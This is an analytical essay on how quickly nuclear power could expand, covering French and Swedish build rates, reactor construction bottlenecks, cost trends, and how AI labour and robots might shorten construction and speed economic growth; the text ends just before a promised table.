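The world's record years came during the French boom. Builders started work on more than 40 reactors in 1976, and utilities connected 33 reactors, or about 31 GWe, in each of 1984 and 1985. Utilities connected only 6.8 GWe in 2024 and 3.0 GWe in 2025, according to Renewable Energy Industry's *Global nuclear power plant market stagnates in 2025* (2026). Of the 104 reactors that started up over the past two decades, 51 are Chinese, and without them the world's reactor count would have fallen by 48, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). The pace may be picking up a little, since China connected four reactors in the first seven months of this year, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026).

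The trade magazine OGN estimates that tripling nuclear output by 2050, the industry's most ambitious official target, would take about 28 GWe of new capacity a year. The world would have to add capacity as fast as it did in the mid-1980s, every year until 2050.

### The quarrel over how to measure speed

China's row in the table illustrates the dispute. China has recently added more nuclear output each year, in terawatt-hours, than France did at its peak, but about a twentieth as much per person.

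In a 2016 *Science* article on Chinese and American cooperation, Cao and his co-authors ranked countries by the carbon-free electricity they added per person during their fastest decade. Sweden and France ranked far ahead of any country's wind and solar programme. Lovins criticised the article in a letter to the journal, and Cao, Cohen and colleagues, with Qvist as an additional author, replied there in *Nuclear power* (2016). Lovins was not satisfied and wrote a full paper with three colleagues.

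Lovins and colleagues accept that output per person may be a fair way to compare countries, but say that it cannot compare technologies, because a technology looks slow if the country that uses it most has a lot of people. They also object to the countries Cao's group chose, and say the group ignored the years a country spends setting up regulators before it can build anything and the risk that a project never produces electricity. They conclude that renewables add more electricity each year, in absolute terms, than nuclear power ever has. They also point out that in Cao's own data, renewables were growing faster than nuclear power within China.

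Greentech Media reported two main replies from Qvist. He argued that comparing the programmes of a country of 1.4 billion people and a country of 67 million makes no sense without adjusting for size. He also pointed out that, for some countries, Lovins's team had added up ten years of generation and forgotten to divide by ten, which made the yearly figures ten times too high. Titiaan Palazzi, a co-author of the critique, admitted the error but said it did not affect the main findings, because renewables had still grown faster over one, three and ten years. To Qvist, the mistake showed how carelessly the team had handled the data.

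Palazzi seems to be right that the main finding survives, since it rests on world totals, which the error did not affect. Those totals show which technology is expanding faster now, and for years that has been renewables. But output per person shows how fast a country can expand a technology when it commits to it, and by that measure France and Sweden were exceptional. That speed is mostly what matters in a takeoff, although the size of the economy is a better yardstick than population, because building reactors takes factories and builders.

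The 2016 comparison by Cao's group used wind and solar figures for 2004 to 2014, when both industries were small. Data scientist Hannah Ritchie redid the chart with data up to 2023 in Sustainability by Numbers' *Can solar and wind ever match the rollout rates of nuclear power*. Over the ten years to 2023, Denmark added 178 kilowatt-hours of wind and solar output per person per year, more than the United States added with reactors in the 1980s. Over the last five of those years, some countries added more than 300 kilowatt-hours per person per year, but none matched France's or Sweden's nuclear build rates.

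Worldwide, the result was different. Ritchie found that nuclear growth never exceeded about 40 kilowatt-hours per person per year, and that solar and wind had each beaten nuclear's 1980s average. Solar growth has since risen well above nuclear's peak. Panels generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, and because solar output doubles roughly every three years, it must have grown by nearly 600 terawatt-hours that year, or about 70 kilowatt-hours per person.

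Ritchie also pointed out that nuclear power boomed while electricity demand was growing quickly, whereas recent wind and solar plants in rich countries have mostly had to replace existing power stations. That helps to explain why no rich country has matched the old French and Swedish rates with renewables. It also suggests that a takeoff, with demand growing faster than ever, would make it easier to build any kind of power plant quickly.

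### Sweden's pace for the whole world

World electricity use averages about 3,900 kilowatt-hours per person a year, including what factories and offices use. Sweden added 652 kilowatt-hours of nuclear output per person each year, so it took six years to add that much. If all 8.25 billion people added nuclear output at the Swedish rate, that would add about 5,400 terawatt-hours a year and double world electricity in six years.

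But Sweden around 1980 was about three times as rich per person as the world was in 2014, so Qvist and Brook prefer to scale by economic output. Sweden's steady rate was 24.9 kilowatt-hours a year for every $1,000 of GDP, in 2005 dollars. At that rate, the world economy of 2014 would add roughly 1,500 terawatt-hours a year, enough to double today's electricity in about 21 years. The world economy has grown by about a third since then, so the same rate would now add some 2,100 terawatt-hours a year and double today's electricity in 15 years.

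| Pace | Output added each year (TWh) | Large reactors each year | Years to add as much as today's world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden 1975–1986, per person | 5,400 | 740 | 6 |
| France 1980–1990, per person | 3,600 | 490 | 9 |
| Sweden 1975–1986, per dollar of GDP, 2025 economy | 2,100 | 290 | 15 |
| Sweden 1975–1986, per dollar of GDP, 2014 economy | 1,500 | 205 | 21 |
| World record, 1984 and 1985 | 230 | 31 | 140 |

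Even the GDP-scaled rates are seven to nine times the most the world has ever connected in a year. Nuclear output has grown by only about 25 terawatt-hours a year since 2012, according to OGN.

Qvist and Brook based their headline estimate of 25 to 34 years on Sweden's average additions over longer periods, rather than on the steady rate. They thought it would be unfair to leave out the slow early years, when a country plans and builds but generates nothing. Including those years lowered the rate to 12.4 kilowatt-hours per $1,000 of GDP counting from the start of research, or 14.7 counting from the first construction.

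Next they worked out how much electricity the reactors would have to supply. Fossil fuels and existing reactors together generated about 17,700 terawatt-hours. Electricity demand had recently outgrown GDP by about 10 percent over a decade. They allowed for twice that, which brought the total to about 21,300 terawatt-hours. Economic growth does not affect the result, because they assumed that a bigger economy would need more electricity and could build more reactors in the same proportion.

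Dividing the total by the yearly additions gives 27 years at the lower Swedish rate and 23 at the higher one, or about 25 on average. The French rates of 8.8 and 11.1 give 38 and 30 years, or 34 on average. The range of 25 to 34 years is therefore the span between the two countries' averages, not a confidence interval, and both come from the most successful programmes on record. It also assumes that every large economy starts at about the same time and keeps up that pace for a quarter of a century, while France and Sweden each did so for less than two decades.

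### A steady amount against a steady percentage

In both countries, once the programme was running, the amount added each year stayed roughly level. Sweden added 5.4 terawatt-hours a year, which was about 45 percent growth in 1975, when its reactors generated 12 terawatt-hours, but only about 8 percent by 1986. In a takeoff, the percentage has to hold steady, so the amount added has to keep rising. If world nuclear output doubled every year from today's 2,700 terawatt-hours, it would grow by 5,400 in the second year, matching Sweden's rate per person, and by 10,800 in the third.

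Scaling by GDP partly solves this, and how far depends on how fast the economy grows. Suppose that each year the world adds an amount of nuclear output *a* for every $1,000 of GDP, and that GDP grows at a continuous rate *g*. Nuclear output then settles at a constant ratio to GDP, and that ratio is *a* divided by *g*. At Sweden's steady rate, *a* is 24.9 kilowatt-hours. The world now uses about 380 kilowatt-hours of electricity for every $1,000 of GDP, in the same 2005 dollars. The share of electricity that reactors could supply is then as follows, if electricity use keeps pace with GDP and no reactor retires:

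| Doubling time of the economy | Growth rate *g* | Nuclear output per $1,000 of GDP (kWh) | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (about today's pace) | 3% | 830 | all of it, with room to spare |
| 10.6 years | 6.6% | 380 | 100% |
| 5 years | 14% | 180 | 47% |
| 3 years | 23% | 108 | 28% |
| 1 year | 69% | 36 | 9% |

At the economic growth rates Qvist and Brook considered, a building effort like Sweden's would be more than enough to run the world's grid on reactors. It would fall short if the economy doubled faster than about every eleven years, and if the economy doubled every year, it would be about a tenth of what was needed.

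### Whether the record is a ceiling

A tenfold increase may be affordable, because the French programme took a small share of GDP. It cost about 400 billion francs in 1993 money, excluding interest during construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*. That was around 5.5 percent of one year's French GDP, which EDF spread over some twenty years, for an average of roughly 0.3 percent a year. EDF paid half out of its own revenue and borrowed most of the rest. A country that treated electricity as the main obstacle to its growth could plausibly spend ten times that share of GDP.

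It is unclear whether ten times the money would buy ten times the reactors. The programmes that might have shown this all ended for reasons other than a limit on how fast they could build. France ran out of demand for new reactors, and Sweden voted to stop. American utilities ordered reactors even faster than France in the early 1970s, but cancelled 138 of them, by Global Chance's count. China's programme does not answer the question either, because relative to GDP it has been adding nuclear output at only about a tenth of Sweden's pace.

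French construction times suggest that building many reactors at once need not, by itself, slow construction. The 28 reactors of the CP1 and CP2 series overlapped heavily, yet they took only two to four months longer on average than the six before them. The long delays came later, when designs were bigger and newer and orders were fewer. However, Framatome's forging press could make shells for only four or five reactors a year, slightly fewer than EDF was ordering at the peak, so a faster programme would have needed a second press.

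The historical build rates may be close to a real limit, or they may only reflect how much France and Sweden wanted to build. Settling this would take a country that kept ordering one design at several times the French share of GDP, with buyers for all the electricity. The rates would prove to be close to a limit if construction times stretched to ten years as orders increased, but not if each reactor still took about five and a half years.

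## What sets the pace of reactor building, and what abundant AI labour would change

The six reactors of France's first series took an average of 63 months each to build. Zhangzhou 2, a Chinese reactor that reached the grid in November 2025, took 62 months, according to the World Nuclear Association. It is larger and has more safety systems, so its builders did more work in that time, but half a century of better cranes, computers and welding machines has not shortened construction. Whether AI could shorten it depends on what takes up those five years.

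### From an empty site to a running reactor

A large reactor needs firm ground, a strong grid connection and a river or sea that can carry away about two gigawatts of waste heat. Surveyors usually spend one to three years drilling test holes and studying past earthquakes and floods. A regulator then reviews the site and the design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years to review the application for two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia. In China, the government approved the first pair of reactors at Taipingling in April 2019, and construction of the second began 18 months later, according to Xinhua's *Hualong One nuclear power unit starts operation in south China* (2026).

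Buyers order the biggest parts early, often before they have a licence. The hardest to make is the pressure vessel, a steel container with walls about 20 centimetres thick that holds the reactor core. Steelmakers cast ingots of up to 600 tonnes, forge them into rings under a press, and weld the rings together. Steam generators, which use hot water from the core to boil a separate supply of water for the turbine, also need large forgings. A vessel typically takes three to five years from order to delivery.

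Construction officially begins with the base slab, a single block of concrete under the whole reactor building. At Zhaoyuan 2, which China started this year, the slab is 54 metres across and 3.7 metres thick. Crews planned to place its 8,800 cubic metres of concrete in one pour lasting about 60 hours, according to Global Times' *China's first Hualong-One nuclear power station fitted with cooling towers starts construction*. They cannot stop halfway, because a joint or a crack would weaken the foundation. Crews then build the walls of the containment, a thick concrete shell that has to hold in radioactive material after an accident. At Zhangzhou 3, they finished concreting the inner dome in early October, according to World Nuclear News' *Concreting milestones at Chinese Hualong One units* (2026). That was about 32 months after they had poured the first concrete.

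Meanwhile, other crews lower the vessel and steam generators into place, weld thousands of pipes and pull hundreds of kilometres of cable. A reactor building has little room, so one trade often has to wait for another to leave.

In commissioning, the last stage, engineers fill the cooling circuit, pressurise it beyond its working level and heat the whole plant without fuel. They then load the fuel, start the chain reaction and raise the power in steps. At Zhangzhou 2, operators loaded fuel in October 2025, connected to the grid on 22 November, ran the reactor at full power for 168 hours and began commercial operation on 1 January 2026, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Căn cứ điện hạt nhân lớn nhất hành tinh* (2026).

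The table gives rough times for an experienced builder. Because the stages overlap, they add up to much more than a project takes.

| Stage | Typical time | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying the site | 1 to 3 years | design work |
| Licensing | 1.5 to 4 years | surveying, early orders |
| Making the vessel and steam generators | 3 to 5 years | licensing, concrete work |
| Preparing the ground | 1 to 1.5 years | licensing, where the law allows it |
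| Concrete and steel structures | 2.5 to 3 years | installation |
| Installing pipes, cables and machines | 2 to 3 years | structures, early tests |
| Commissioning | 9 to 18 months | the end of installation |

### The fastest and slowest builds

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, a 1.3 GWe reactor that Tokyo Electric built on Japan's west coast, is one of the fastest-built large reactors on record. It took 39 months from first concrete on 3 November 1992 to grid connection on 29 January 1996, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Kashiwazaki Kariwa 6*. The whole project took 62 months, from the start of site work in September 1991 to commercial operation in November 1996, according to *Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6* by JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry forum.

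| Reactor | Country | First concrete to grid |
|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Japan | 39 months |
| Zhangzhou 2 | China | 62 months |
| Average of the 16 reactors connected from 2023 to 2025 | nine countries | 131 months |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | United States | about 11 years for the pair |
| Rajasthan 7 | India | 163 months |
| Flamanville 3 | France | 17 years |

Tokyo Electric had already gained experience by building five reactors on the site. *Development of Innovative Construction Technologies for ABWRs*, a paper by the company's engineers, reports that construction times fell from the first unit to the seventh. The biggest drop came when the company switched to a new design, the advanced boiling-water reactor. But the design did not guarantee speed. Two later reactors of the same type at other Japanese plants took close to four years each, and Taiwan gave up on a pair after about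 fifteen years of work.

*Development of Advanced Concept for Shortening Construction Period of ABWR Plant* describes a plan by Toshiba, Hitachi and two construction firms to build a reactor in 21.5 months from first concrete to fuel loading, compared with 37 months at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Builders normally tie a dense cage of steel bars, put up moulds around it, pour the concrete and take the moulds down. Under the plan, a factory would make each wall as a pair of linked steel plates, which crews would lift into place and fill with concrete. The plates would replace both the bars and the moulds. Equipment would arrive in large finished blocks. Nobody has tried the full schedule. Tokyo Electric started its next plant a few weeks before the Fukushima accident of 2011 and stopped work soon after.

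Wartime reactors were built faster still. DuPont, the chemical company, began building the B reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, in October 1943 to make plutonium for atomic bombs. Operators loaded fuel 11 months later and started the reactor on 26 September 1944, according to the US Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020). Workers began assembling the reactor itself in February 1944. They finished the base and radiation shields by mid-May, laid the graphite blocks in another month, and spent two more months on pipes and wiring, according to OSTI, the department's science information office. DuPont completed two near-identical reactors, D and F, within six months of the first.

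B Reactor was much simpler than a power station. It had no turbine, pressure vessel or containment, and its cooling water came from the Columbia River and flowed back into it. More than 45,000 people worked at Hanford, according to the National Park Service's *Hanford*, and no regulator or court could hold them up. Hanford therefore shows only that a government can assemble a large reactor core and its cooling pipes in under a year if it puts everything else aside.

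At the slow end, EDF connected Flamanville 3 in December 2024, 18 years after site work began and 17 after the first concrete was poured. The reactor reached full power only a year later and had to stop again this autumn, partly to replace the lid of the pressure vessel, according to Infodujour's *Nucléaire : la France rattrapée par le climat, l'Ukraine par la guerre* (2026). The two Vogtle reactors cost $35 billion, according to *The New York Times*'s *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality* (2025). Both projects used new designs in countries that had hardly built a reactor for 15 years or more.

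### Whether practice makes reactors cheaper

Cost records help show how fast reactors can be built, because most of a reactor's cost is labour. If each reactor takes less labour as builders repeat a design, an economy that builds thousands will build them faster over time. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If cost falls in proportion to *x*^(−*b*), where *x* is the number of units built, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). Forecasters commonly assume a learning rate of 1 to 10 percent for reactors.

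*The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that the real cost per kilowatt of French reactors roughly tripled between the first and the last, although France had one buyer, one builder, standard designs and a steady regulator. Grubler called this "negative learning by doing". *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used cost figures that the French state auditor had published in 2012 and found a smaller increase. It concluded that costs rose because EDF moved to bigger reactors, and that later units were cheaper than earlier ones of the same size and type.

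In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus widened the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. Their paper, summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". They argued that the United States was the outlier. Costs fell continuously in South Korea, where one company designs, builds and runs all the reactors.

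Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected within weeks in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. Lovering's team had compared overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction, a large part of the bill for any project that takes a decade. Koomey's team also pointed out that the French auditor had left €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs out of its total. Including those costs and all the interest raises the cost of the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion. South Korea was the only country in the data where costs had fallen since the 1970s, and its figures came from the national utility, with no independent audit.

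Koomey and colleagues are right that costs rose almost everywhere, but Lovering's team claimed only that the rise was not inevitable, which one sound counterexample would prove. China is now the best candidate. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that construction costs there halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, while American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. The B1M, a construction news channel, puts the price of a Chinese reactor at about $2 a watt, against as much as $15 in the United States.

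China's savings came largely from making parts at home. Some Chinese tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imported ones. A country can replace its imports only once, which may be why costs have levelled off. The Chinese record is good evidence that a steady programme can hold costs down, but weak evidence that the thousandth reactor will be much cheaper than the hundredth. Independent auditors have not checked the Chinese figures.

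The most useful study for judging the effect of AI is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020). Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined the cost of 107 US plants and found a learning rate of minus 115 percent, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Because the average could hide progress on particular designs, they also looked separately at the four standard designs that US utilities had built most. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

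They then compared the itemised costs of one standard plant in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs caused 72 percent of the increase. These are costs such as engineering, supervision, scheduling and temporary buildings, rather than the reactor's own steel, concrete and machines. Regulators kept issuing new rules, designers kept changing drawings in response, and crews tore out finished work and did it again. In recent plants, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that plants used only 25 to 50 percent more material in 1980 than in the early 1970s, and that labour makes up about 80 percent of indirect costs. Most of the cost increase in the United States therefore came from slow and repeated human work, much of it in offices.

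### Where building stands at the end of 2026

On 1 July 2026, 73 reactors were under construction, the most since 1987 but far fewer than the 234 in 1979. The count comes from the annual *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, as summarised by the anti-nuclear campaigner Jim Green in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (2026). Green stresses that 37 of the 73 are in China. Builders started twelve reactors in 2025, nine of them in China, two in Russia and one in South Korea. Utilities connected four reactors to the grid that year and closed seven. In the first half of 2026 they connected two more, both in China, and closed none.

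China now has 64 reactors running, totalling about 69 GWe, and another 56 under construction or approved, according to Global Times. The government approved eight of those on 31 July. Six will use the Hualong One, China's standard large design, and two the slightly larger Guohe One (World Nuclear News, *China approves construction of eight more reactors*, 2026). Officials aim for 110 GWe by 2030, and the industry expects 200 GWe by 2040. Reaching 200 GWe would require adding about 10 GWe a year and doubling the fleet roughly every nine years.

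Russia builds most of the rest. It has 29 reactors under construction, 22 of them abroad. Over the past decade, 94 percent of new reactors worldwide have followed Chinese or Russian designs, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

Western governments have larger ambitions but few projects. The United States, Britain and France led a pledge in 2023 to triple world nuclear capacity by 2050. *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (Quiggin, 2026) points out that the three have so far made one final investment decision between them, for two reactors at Sizewell C in England that will start up in the late 2030s at best. The *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (World Nuclear Association, 2026) finds that governments' targets for 2050 include 559 GWe that no company has yet proposed to build, which is more than the capacity of all the reactors running today.

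The United States has changed its nuclear policy, but in June 2026 it was still building no large reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and set targets of ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and 400 GWe of capacity by 2050, four times that of the present fleet. The Department of Energy also began a pilot programme in which companies build test reactors under the department's authority, without a commission licence. It wanted at least three of them to start a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. On 24 July, World Nuclear News reported that Oklo, a company in the programme, had clearance to start up its test reactor, so at least that one missed the date. Test reactors are small and many will never feed a grid, so they are a better trial of quick approval than of quick construction.

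### Small reactors as a shortcut

Small modular reactors produce less than about 300 megawatts each, and their designers hope to save time as well as money. A small vessel does not need one of the few giant forging presses, and a factory could assemble most of the plant while crews prepare the ground. Vendors often promise that on-site construction will take two or three years.

No company has yet made reactors this way. If the definition doesn't require factory production, Green counts two small power plants in operation, one in China and one in Russia, and five under construction. The Chinese plant took nine years to build and the Russian one, which floats, took more than twelve. China started a 125-megawatt reactor called Linglong One in July 2021 and was still building it five years later, which is about as long as it takes to build a Hualong One with nine times the output.

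All three were the first of their kind, and crews assembled them largely by hand. They show that small size alone does not make a reactor quick to build. If small reactors prove faster to build, it will be because factories produce them in long runs. Those factories would first have to learn to make parts that pass nuclear inspection, which has been slow for large reactors.

### What AI and robots could speed up

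Engineering and supervision would probably change first. AI systems could draw every pipe and cable before anyone pours concrete, check that no two collide, and rework the plan overnight when a part arrives late. That would remove much of the repeated work that Eash-Gates and colleagues blame for rising costs. They also recommend automating construction and using less material.

Robots could work nearly all 168 hours of the week, including in cramped or hot spaces, while a crew on a 50-hour week works less than a third of them. The gain in working hours would be smaller on sites that already run several shifts, as many Chinese ones do.

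China is already automating the production of reactor parts. Global Times visited a new factory in Jiangsu province that makes nuclear pipe sections, where driverless carts carry pipes between machines that cut, grind and weld them. Each steam generator contains a steel plate nearly a metre thick with more than 10,000 holes. Workers used to check every hole by hand, but Shanghai Electric has automated part of the inspection. Another team is turning a welding instructor's 36 years of experience into data for an AI welding system.

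These examples show that machines can do precise nuclear work in a factory, but not yet that they make reactor construction faster. The factory's chief designer said that smart manufacturing can shorten construction, but the state-owned newspaper that reported this gave no figure. Building sites are also harder for robots than factory floors because the surroundings change every day. This matters less when more of the plant is finished in a factory, which was the idea behind the Japanese 21.5-month plan.

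Quality assurance depends on both labour and politics. Every safety-related weld in a reactor needs a record of who made it, with what material, and how it passed inspection. AI could inspect every weld as it cools and keep complete records, but a human inspector now signs for the work, and regulators would have to accept AI inspection instead. If people still had to check everything, the number of human inspectors would limit how many reactors could be built.

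### Steel, concrete and start-up tests

Heavy forging limits how fast reactors can be built, but robots could overcome much of this limit by building more presses. Framatome's 1975 press made vessel shells for four or five reactors a year. Building 4,000 reactors in five years would require shells for 800 a year, or about 180 such presses. Only a handful exist, but building 180 would take little steel for an economy that is doubling its industry. Most of the three to five years needed to make a vessel goes on queues, machining, welding and inspection. The physical limits on forging are much shorter, since a 600-tonne ingot takes days to solidify and more days to heat through again. In 2024 the British company Sheffield Forgemasters used an electron beam to weld a full-size demonstration vessel for a small reactor in less than 24 hours, a job that takes about a year with ordinary methods.

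Concrete work is harder to speed up. Concrete gains most of its strength within a week and its rated strength in about four. Cement also gives off heat as it hardens, and a slab 3.7 metres thick needs several weeks to cool. If the middle stays much hotter than the surface, the slab cracks. A containment wall 50 metres tall that rises 2.5 metres at a time takes 20 pours, and a week's wait after each adds up to nearly five months. Builders can shorten these waits with cooling pipes, faster-setting mixes, steel-plate walls, or moulds that move slowly upwards during a continuous pour, as they do for silos and chimneys.

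Commissioning takes a minimum amount of time because engineers have to heat and cool thick steel gradually, load more than 150 fuel assemblies one at a time, and hold the reactor at each power level long enough to measure it. Zhangzhou 2 went from fuel loading to commercial operation in under three months, while Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took nearly eleven months from its first chain reaction. Zhangzhou 2's time is probably close to the shortest that present test rules allow. Identical reactors might need fewer tests after the first hundred or so, if regulators agreed.

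These waits total roughly ten months: one for the slab, five for the walls, and three or four for commissioning. If they stayed fixed and robots did everything else in Zhangzhou 2's 62 months three times as fast, the reactor would take 27 months. To get below two years, robots would have to work almost four times as fast. Building a reactor in six months would require a different design that avoids thick concrete, however many robots were available. The estimate is crude because some waits overlap with other work, but it suggests that a takeoff could cut construction times by more than half, though not by a factor of ten.

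### Permission, money and buyers

AI could write a licence application in days and check one nearly as fast. A regulator could also approve a standard design once and then review only each new site. China's government already approves reactors in batches, and approved 46 between 2021 and 2025. But much of the time in a Western review goes on public hearings, court challenges and waiting for test results, and a legislature would have to decide to shorten those. A serious accident could lengthen every review at once, as happened in the United States after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

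Public consent depends even less on labour. In June, about thirty organisations asked France's highest administrative court to strike down a decree that they think speeds up nuclear projects at the expense of environmental law. French towns may well accept new reactors next to existing ones, where many families work at the plant, but a programme of thousands of reactors would need many new sites without that local support. China's central government can move faster, but even it has built only on the coast since Fukushima.

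Cheap robot labour would reduce the financing that reactors need, but the faster the economy grew, the more each year of construction would cost, as Binder argues. EDF now expects its next six reactors to cost €72.8 billion in 2020 money, 41 percent more than it estimated in 2021, and the first will not open until 2038. The state plans to lend 60 percent of the total from a popular savings scheme, but political parties and unions object.

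Weak demand ended the French programme, but it would hardly hold builders back in a takeoff, as long as reactors came online before solar panels and gas turbines had met the demand.

### What would settle it

The clearest proof of faster construction would be for builders to complete a standard large reactor in under two years, from first concrete to grid connection, ten or twenty times in a row across several sites. A single quick build would prove less, since Japan once managed 39 months and later reactors of the same type took longer. The count should also include the time spent preparing the site and waiting for the pressure vessel, because builders could otherwise leave out delays that came before the official start.

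China should provide an earlier sign. Four of the reactors approved in July are demonstration units for Hualong One 2.0, whose designers promise more automated construction and a shorter schedule. If builders pour the first concrete next year, the first unit should reach the grid around 2031 or 2032 at the present pace. A build time near 40 months would mean that automation had begun to shorten the work on site. Another 60-month build would suggest that better factories alone do not speed up construction.

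## How fast a nuclear-powered economy could double

In a takeoff, faster construction would deliver each reactor sooner and let a fleet of reactors supply the energy for its own growth more quickly. Manufacturers use energy to smelt a reactor's steel, fire its cement and machine its parts long before it delivers any electricity. Its energy payback time is how long the finished plant takes to produce as much energy as went into building it.

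A nuclear fleet's growth rate *g* cannot exceed 1 divided by the energy payback time, which is how long a plant takes to produce the energy used to build it. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*. If the payback time is half a year, a fleet that put all its output into building more plants could grow at a continuous rate of 2 a year and double every 0.35 years. No real fleet could get close to that, because people want electricity for other things. If only a tenth of the output went into new plants, the fleet could double every three and a half years.

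### What delay does to the ceiling

The simple cap assumes that a plant starts up the moment builders spend the energy on it. Suppose instead that they spend it, on average, *L* years earlier. In a fleet growing at rate *g*, today's output then has to pay for additions to a fleet that will be e^(*gL*) times larger by the time they start up. The ceiling becomes:

*g* × e^(*gL*) = 1 / payback time

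The equation has no solution in ordinary algebra, but a computer solves it easily. These are the shortest possible doubling times, in years:

| Payback time | No lag | 3-month lag | 1-year lag | 3-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 6 months | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.98 |

With a three-year construction lag, cutting the payback time from a year to two months only halves the doubling time. Shortening construction would speed up the fleet's growth more than using less steel.

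A single lag of three years between investing energy and generating power is a reasonable approximation for a reactor that takes five years to build. If the energy is invested evenly over construction, the average lag is only two and a half years, but the energy invested earliest has a disproportionate effect on growth. With a six-month energy payback, investing evenly over five years gives a doubling time of 1.45 years, the same as a single three-year lag.

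### Half-built reactors

A fast-growing fleet also needs many plants under construction at once. If each reactor takes *T* years to build, every reactor that will start up in the next *T* years must already be under construction. A fleet that doubles every *D* years will be 2^(*T*/*D*) times its present size in *T* years, so the capacity under construction must be 2^(*T*/*D*) − 1 times the capacity running.

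| Time to build a reactor | Fleet doubles every year | Every 3 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 31 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 27 months | 3.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 6 months | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

History roughly fits the formula. In 1979, 234 reactors were under construction, about as many as were running. World nuclear capacity doubled over the next six or seven years, about as long as it then took to build a reactor.

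If today's 400 GWe of nuclear capacity doubled every year and each reactor took five years to build, about 12,400 large reactors would have to be under construction at once, compared with fewer than 80 now. Most would be barely started, but if builders used materials at a steady rate, the unfinished plants would hold about eight reactors' worth of steel, concrete and machinery for every reactor in operation. With one-year construction, they would hold less than half a reactor's worth for each operating reactor.

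### What a reactor costs in energy and in money

A large light-water plant contains very roughly 50,000 tonnes of steel and 450,000 tonnes of concrete. Making these materials takes about 1.7 million billion joules, and the reactor generates that much electricity in a little over three weeks. Turning the steel into pumps and turbines, running the site and making the first load of fuel take additional energy.

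Published energy payback times for reactors range from about two months to six or seven years. The longest generally include the energy needed to supply fuel for decades, most of which operators spend after start-up and can take from the reactor's own output. Only the energy spent before start-up should count toward the payback time when calculating the growth ceiling. Damon Binder compares published estimates and concludes that today's energy sources typically have payback times of around a year. With payback times between two months and a year, and a three-year lag, the doubling time is at least about one to two years.

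That range is still too optimistic, because building a reactor takes more than energy. It also requires forging presses, cranes, welding robots and the factories that make them, and the reactor's price includes all of these. At 84 percent of full power, one kilowatt of capacity produces about 7,300 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $370 at five cents each. Even with no running costs, a Chinese reactor at $2,000 a kilowatt would take five and a half years to earn back its price, and an American one at $15,000 would take about 40.

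These figures are too pessimistic for a takeoff, since much of the price is wages and interest. Prices also depend heavily on location. According to a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, solar is the cheapest source of electricity in the United States and nuclear the most expensive, but the order varies by country. An estimate for a takeoff needs to count the machines and leave out the wages.

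### An economy that builds itself

Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, made such an estimate for the whole economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The method starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much ore, coal and electricity it takes to make a dollar's worth of steel. Other tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

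If nobody consumes anything and all output goes into growth, the books have to balance like this:

*x* = *Ax* + *Wx* + *gKx*

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. *Ax* is what industries use up in production, *Wx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at rate *g*. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can sustain. The economy reaches that rate only with a particular mix of industries.

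Binder used American tables for 2017, covering 398 industries, and added a robot industry and a data-centre industry to replace all human workers. Robot bodies cost $30,000 each in the central case. If factories kept their present hours, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.56 a year. With round-the-clock shifts and normal stops for maintenance, the rate is 0.79, so the economy would double in about ten and a half months, close to Forethought's rough estimate of a year for robots. Running every machine every hour of the week would give 1.26, but machines need to cool and tools need changing.

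Tables for other rich countries gave similar results, averaging 0.54 a year at present working hours after Binder excluded Ireland and Britain, whose data looked unreliable. In the fastest-growing American economy, construction would make up about a fifth of output instead of a twentieth, and machinery 17 percent instead of 1 percent.

Allowing for poorer ores, a costlier energy supply, and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, Binder lowers the estimated growth rate of the round-the-clock economy to 0.59 a year, or a doubling every 1.2 years. Consumption would slow growth further. Binder estimates elsewhere that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

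### Nuclear, solar and fossil grids

Binder then replaced the power supply. He took US government cost projections for each type of power plant and broke them down into inputs such as steel, electronics and construction. He assumed that every industry switched from fuel to electricity and that one unit of electricity did the work of three units of fuel, which raised total electricity demand by 42 percent. The table gives the maximum annual growth rates with round-the-clock shifts if a single technology powered the whole grid.

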